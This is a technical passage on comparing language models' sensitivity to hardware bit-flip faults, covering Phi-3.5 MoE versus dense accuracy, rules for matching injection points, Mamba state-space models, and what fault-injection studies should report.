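At any plausible rate of uncorrected errors, an operator who wants the most right answers should choose Phi-3.5-MoE, despite its larger expected loss. Without faults, it scores 90.43% on ARC, compared with 85.20% for the dense model, Phi-3.5-mini. If losses simply add up, Phi-3.5-mini would match it only when the MoE model had about ten flipped weights at once and the dense model had about one. The fivefold difference in expected loss matters more for deciding how much protection each model needs.

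The gap is also smaller for computation faults, because the number of operations depends on how many weights a model uses, not how many it stores. Phi-3.5-MoE uses about 6.6 billion parameters per token. In prefill on ARC, it lost 1.30 points per computation fault, compared with 1.12 for the dense model. If the number of faults is proportional to the number of operations, Phi-3.5-MoE's expected loss is about twice the dense model's.

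### Matching injection points

Exposure is enough to compare whole models. Comparing their parts also requires a rule for matching places in one model to places in the other. Three rules are useful, each for a different question.

| Match by | Question it answers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Functional role | Is this part more fragile in one model than in the other? | Parts with no counterpart, or that serve different numbers of heads or tokens |
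| Relative depth | Does fragility depend on position in the stack? | Models with very different numbers of blocks |
| Error size relative to the clean tensor | How well does the rest of the model absorb an error of this size? | Tensors with outliers, attention scores, infinity and NaN |

#### Role

Matching by role means comparing components that do the same job in both models, such as the attention output projection. It works well among Llama-type models and less well for experts, which process only some of the tokens. If the experimenter picks an expert that the golden run uses, the comparison shows how much harm a fault does once a token passes through it. If the experimenter picks experts at random, the result also depends on the chance that no token reaches the faulty expert. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the experimenter has to report which one they made.

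#### Relative depth

The relative depth of block $\ell$ of $N$, counting from 1, is $(\ell-1)/(N-1)$, which runs from 0 at the first block to 1 at the last. We can use it to test the conclusion of Chai and colleagues that a larger model keeps the layer pattern of its smaller relative, with higher peaks. The evidence for a shared pattern is limited to the first few blocks. The earliest blocks stand out in both GPT-2 models, but the later peaks are at relative depths of 0.82 and 0.91 in the smaller model and between 0.37 and 0.77 in the larger one. The isolated peaks in the two Qwen3 models are at 0.67 and 0.89.

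For late faults, distance from the output may matter more than relative depth because it determines how many blocks can still act on the error. Huang and colleagues found the last three or four blocks weakest in models with 28, 30 and 32 blocks. Those depths are too similar to show whether the weak region is a fixed number of blocks or a fixed fraction of the stack. In the 16-block Llama3.2-1B, a fixed fraction would mean only the last two blocks, so testing that model would help distinguish the two.

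#### Error size

The same bit flip can cause errors of different sizes in two models, so the experimenter can instead add an error whose size is a fixed multiple $R$ of the clean tensor's norm. Xia and colleagues measure this ratio, the relative error, to trace faults during training, but here the experimenter sets it in advance. Suppose one token's vector has 3,072 entries in one model and 4,096 in another, with entries of typical magnitude 1 in both. The norms are about 55.4 and 64, so for $R = 10$ the experimenter adds about 554 to one entry in the first model and 640 to one entry in the second.

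The norm used to calculate $R$ has to cover the same span in both models, such as one token. Over a 1,000-token prompt, the norm is about 32 times as large as over one token, so the same error has an $R$ 32 times smaller. Outliers also change what $R$ means. If one of the 4,096 entries is 1,000 and the rest are 1, the norm is about 1,002, and $R = 0.1$ means an error of 100. Without the outlier, it means an error of 6.4. Also dividing the error by the median size of the entries would show this difference. The error has to be spread over the same number of entries in both models too.

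Matching faults by norm is unreliable for attention scores, because adding the same number to every score in a row changes the norm but leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The experimenter should instead match the amount added to a single score and the weight its token had before the fault.

Injecting errors of matched size measures how well a model tolerates errors, but not how often hardware causes them. A model with larger activations may tolerate a given relative error as well as another model does, yet bit flips may still do more damage to it. A full comparison therefore needs two campaigns, one with matched errors to study the architecture and one with ordinary bit flips to estimate risk.

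### Models without attention

The studies in the table of findings all tested transformers with attention. Some language models replace attention with a recurrent or state-space layer, which has no keys, values or attention scores to match. A state-space model such as Mamba instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. For one number $h$ in the state,

$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + b_t\,x_t$$

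where $x_t$ comes from the current token, and $a_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives.

The KV cache is the closest counterpart of the state, since both carry information from earlier tokens. A flipped cache entry stays wrong until the request ends, whereas under the equation an error in the state is multiplied by $a_t$ at every step. With $a_t = 0.9$, an error of 32,768 falls below 1 after 99 steps. Until then it affects every output that uses that part of the state, while attention can give little weight to a token whose cache entry is corrupted.

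Architectures also differ in how many stored numbers are exposed to faults. Mamba-2.8B, a state-space model, has 64 layers, each with 5,120 channels and 16 state numbers per channel, for a total of about 5.2 million. Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size, stores 163,840 numbers per token in its cache. The cache is the same size as Mamba's state at 32 tokens and 100 times as large at 3,200. Even if one flip in the state did much more harm than one in the cache, the state-space model could still have fewer failures on long texts because it has fewer numbers exposed.

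In such a comparison, components can be matched by role only outside the layers. Both types of model have an embedding, a residual stream and an output layer, so an experimenter can corrupt the residual stream at the same relative depth and by the same relative amount to see how the remaining layers respond, whatever they contain. Inside the layers, it makes more sense to flip bits at the same rate in each model's stored memory and compare the expected failures over the same text.

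### What a study should report

Other researchers can compare their results with a study's, or recalculate its averages for a different use, if it reports the following:

- The exact model and software versions, the number format of every tensor, and the number of bits in each group of tensors, including quantisation scales.
- The fault model, including how many bits flip, which ones, how long the fault lasts, and whether error correction would have caught it.
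- The rule for choosing locations, the components left out, and the number of runs and failures for each component.
- Each injection point by module name, role, block number out of the total, token position and stage, with the size of the error relative to the clean tensor.
- The number of questions, the number of faults per question, and how many answers the faults spoiled and repaired.
- The fault-free score, with separate counts of crashes, changed texts and wrong answers.
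- The prompt and answer lengths, batch size, running time and number of operations, so that others can calculate exposure.
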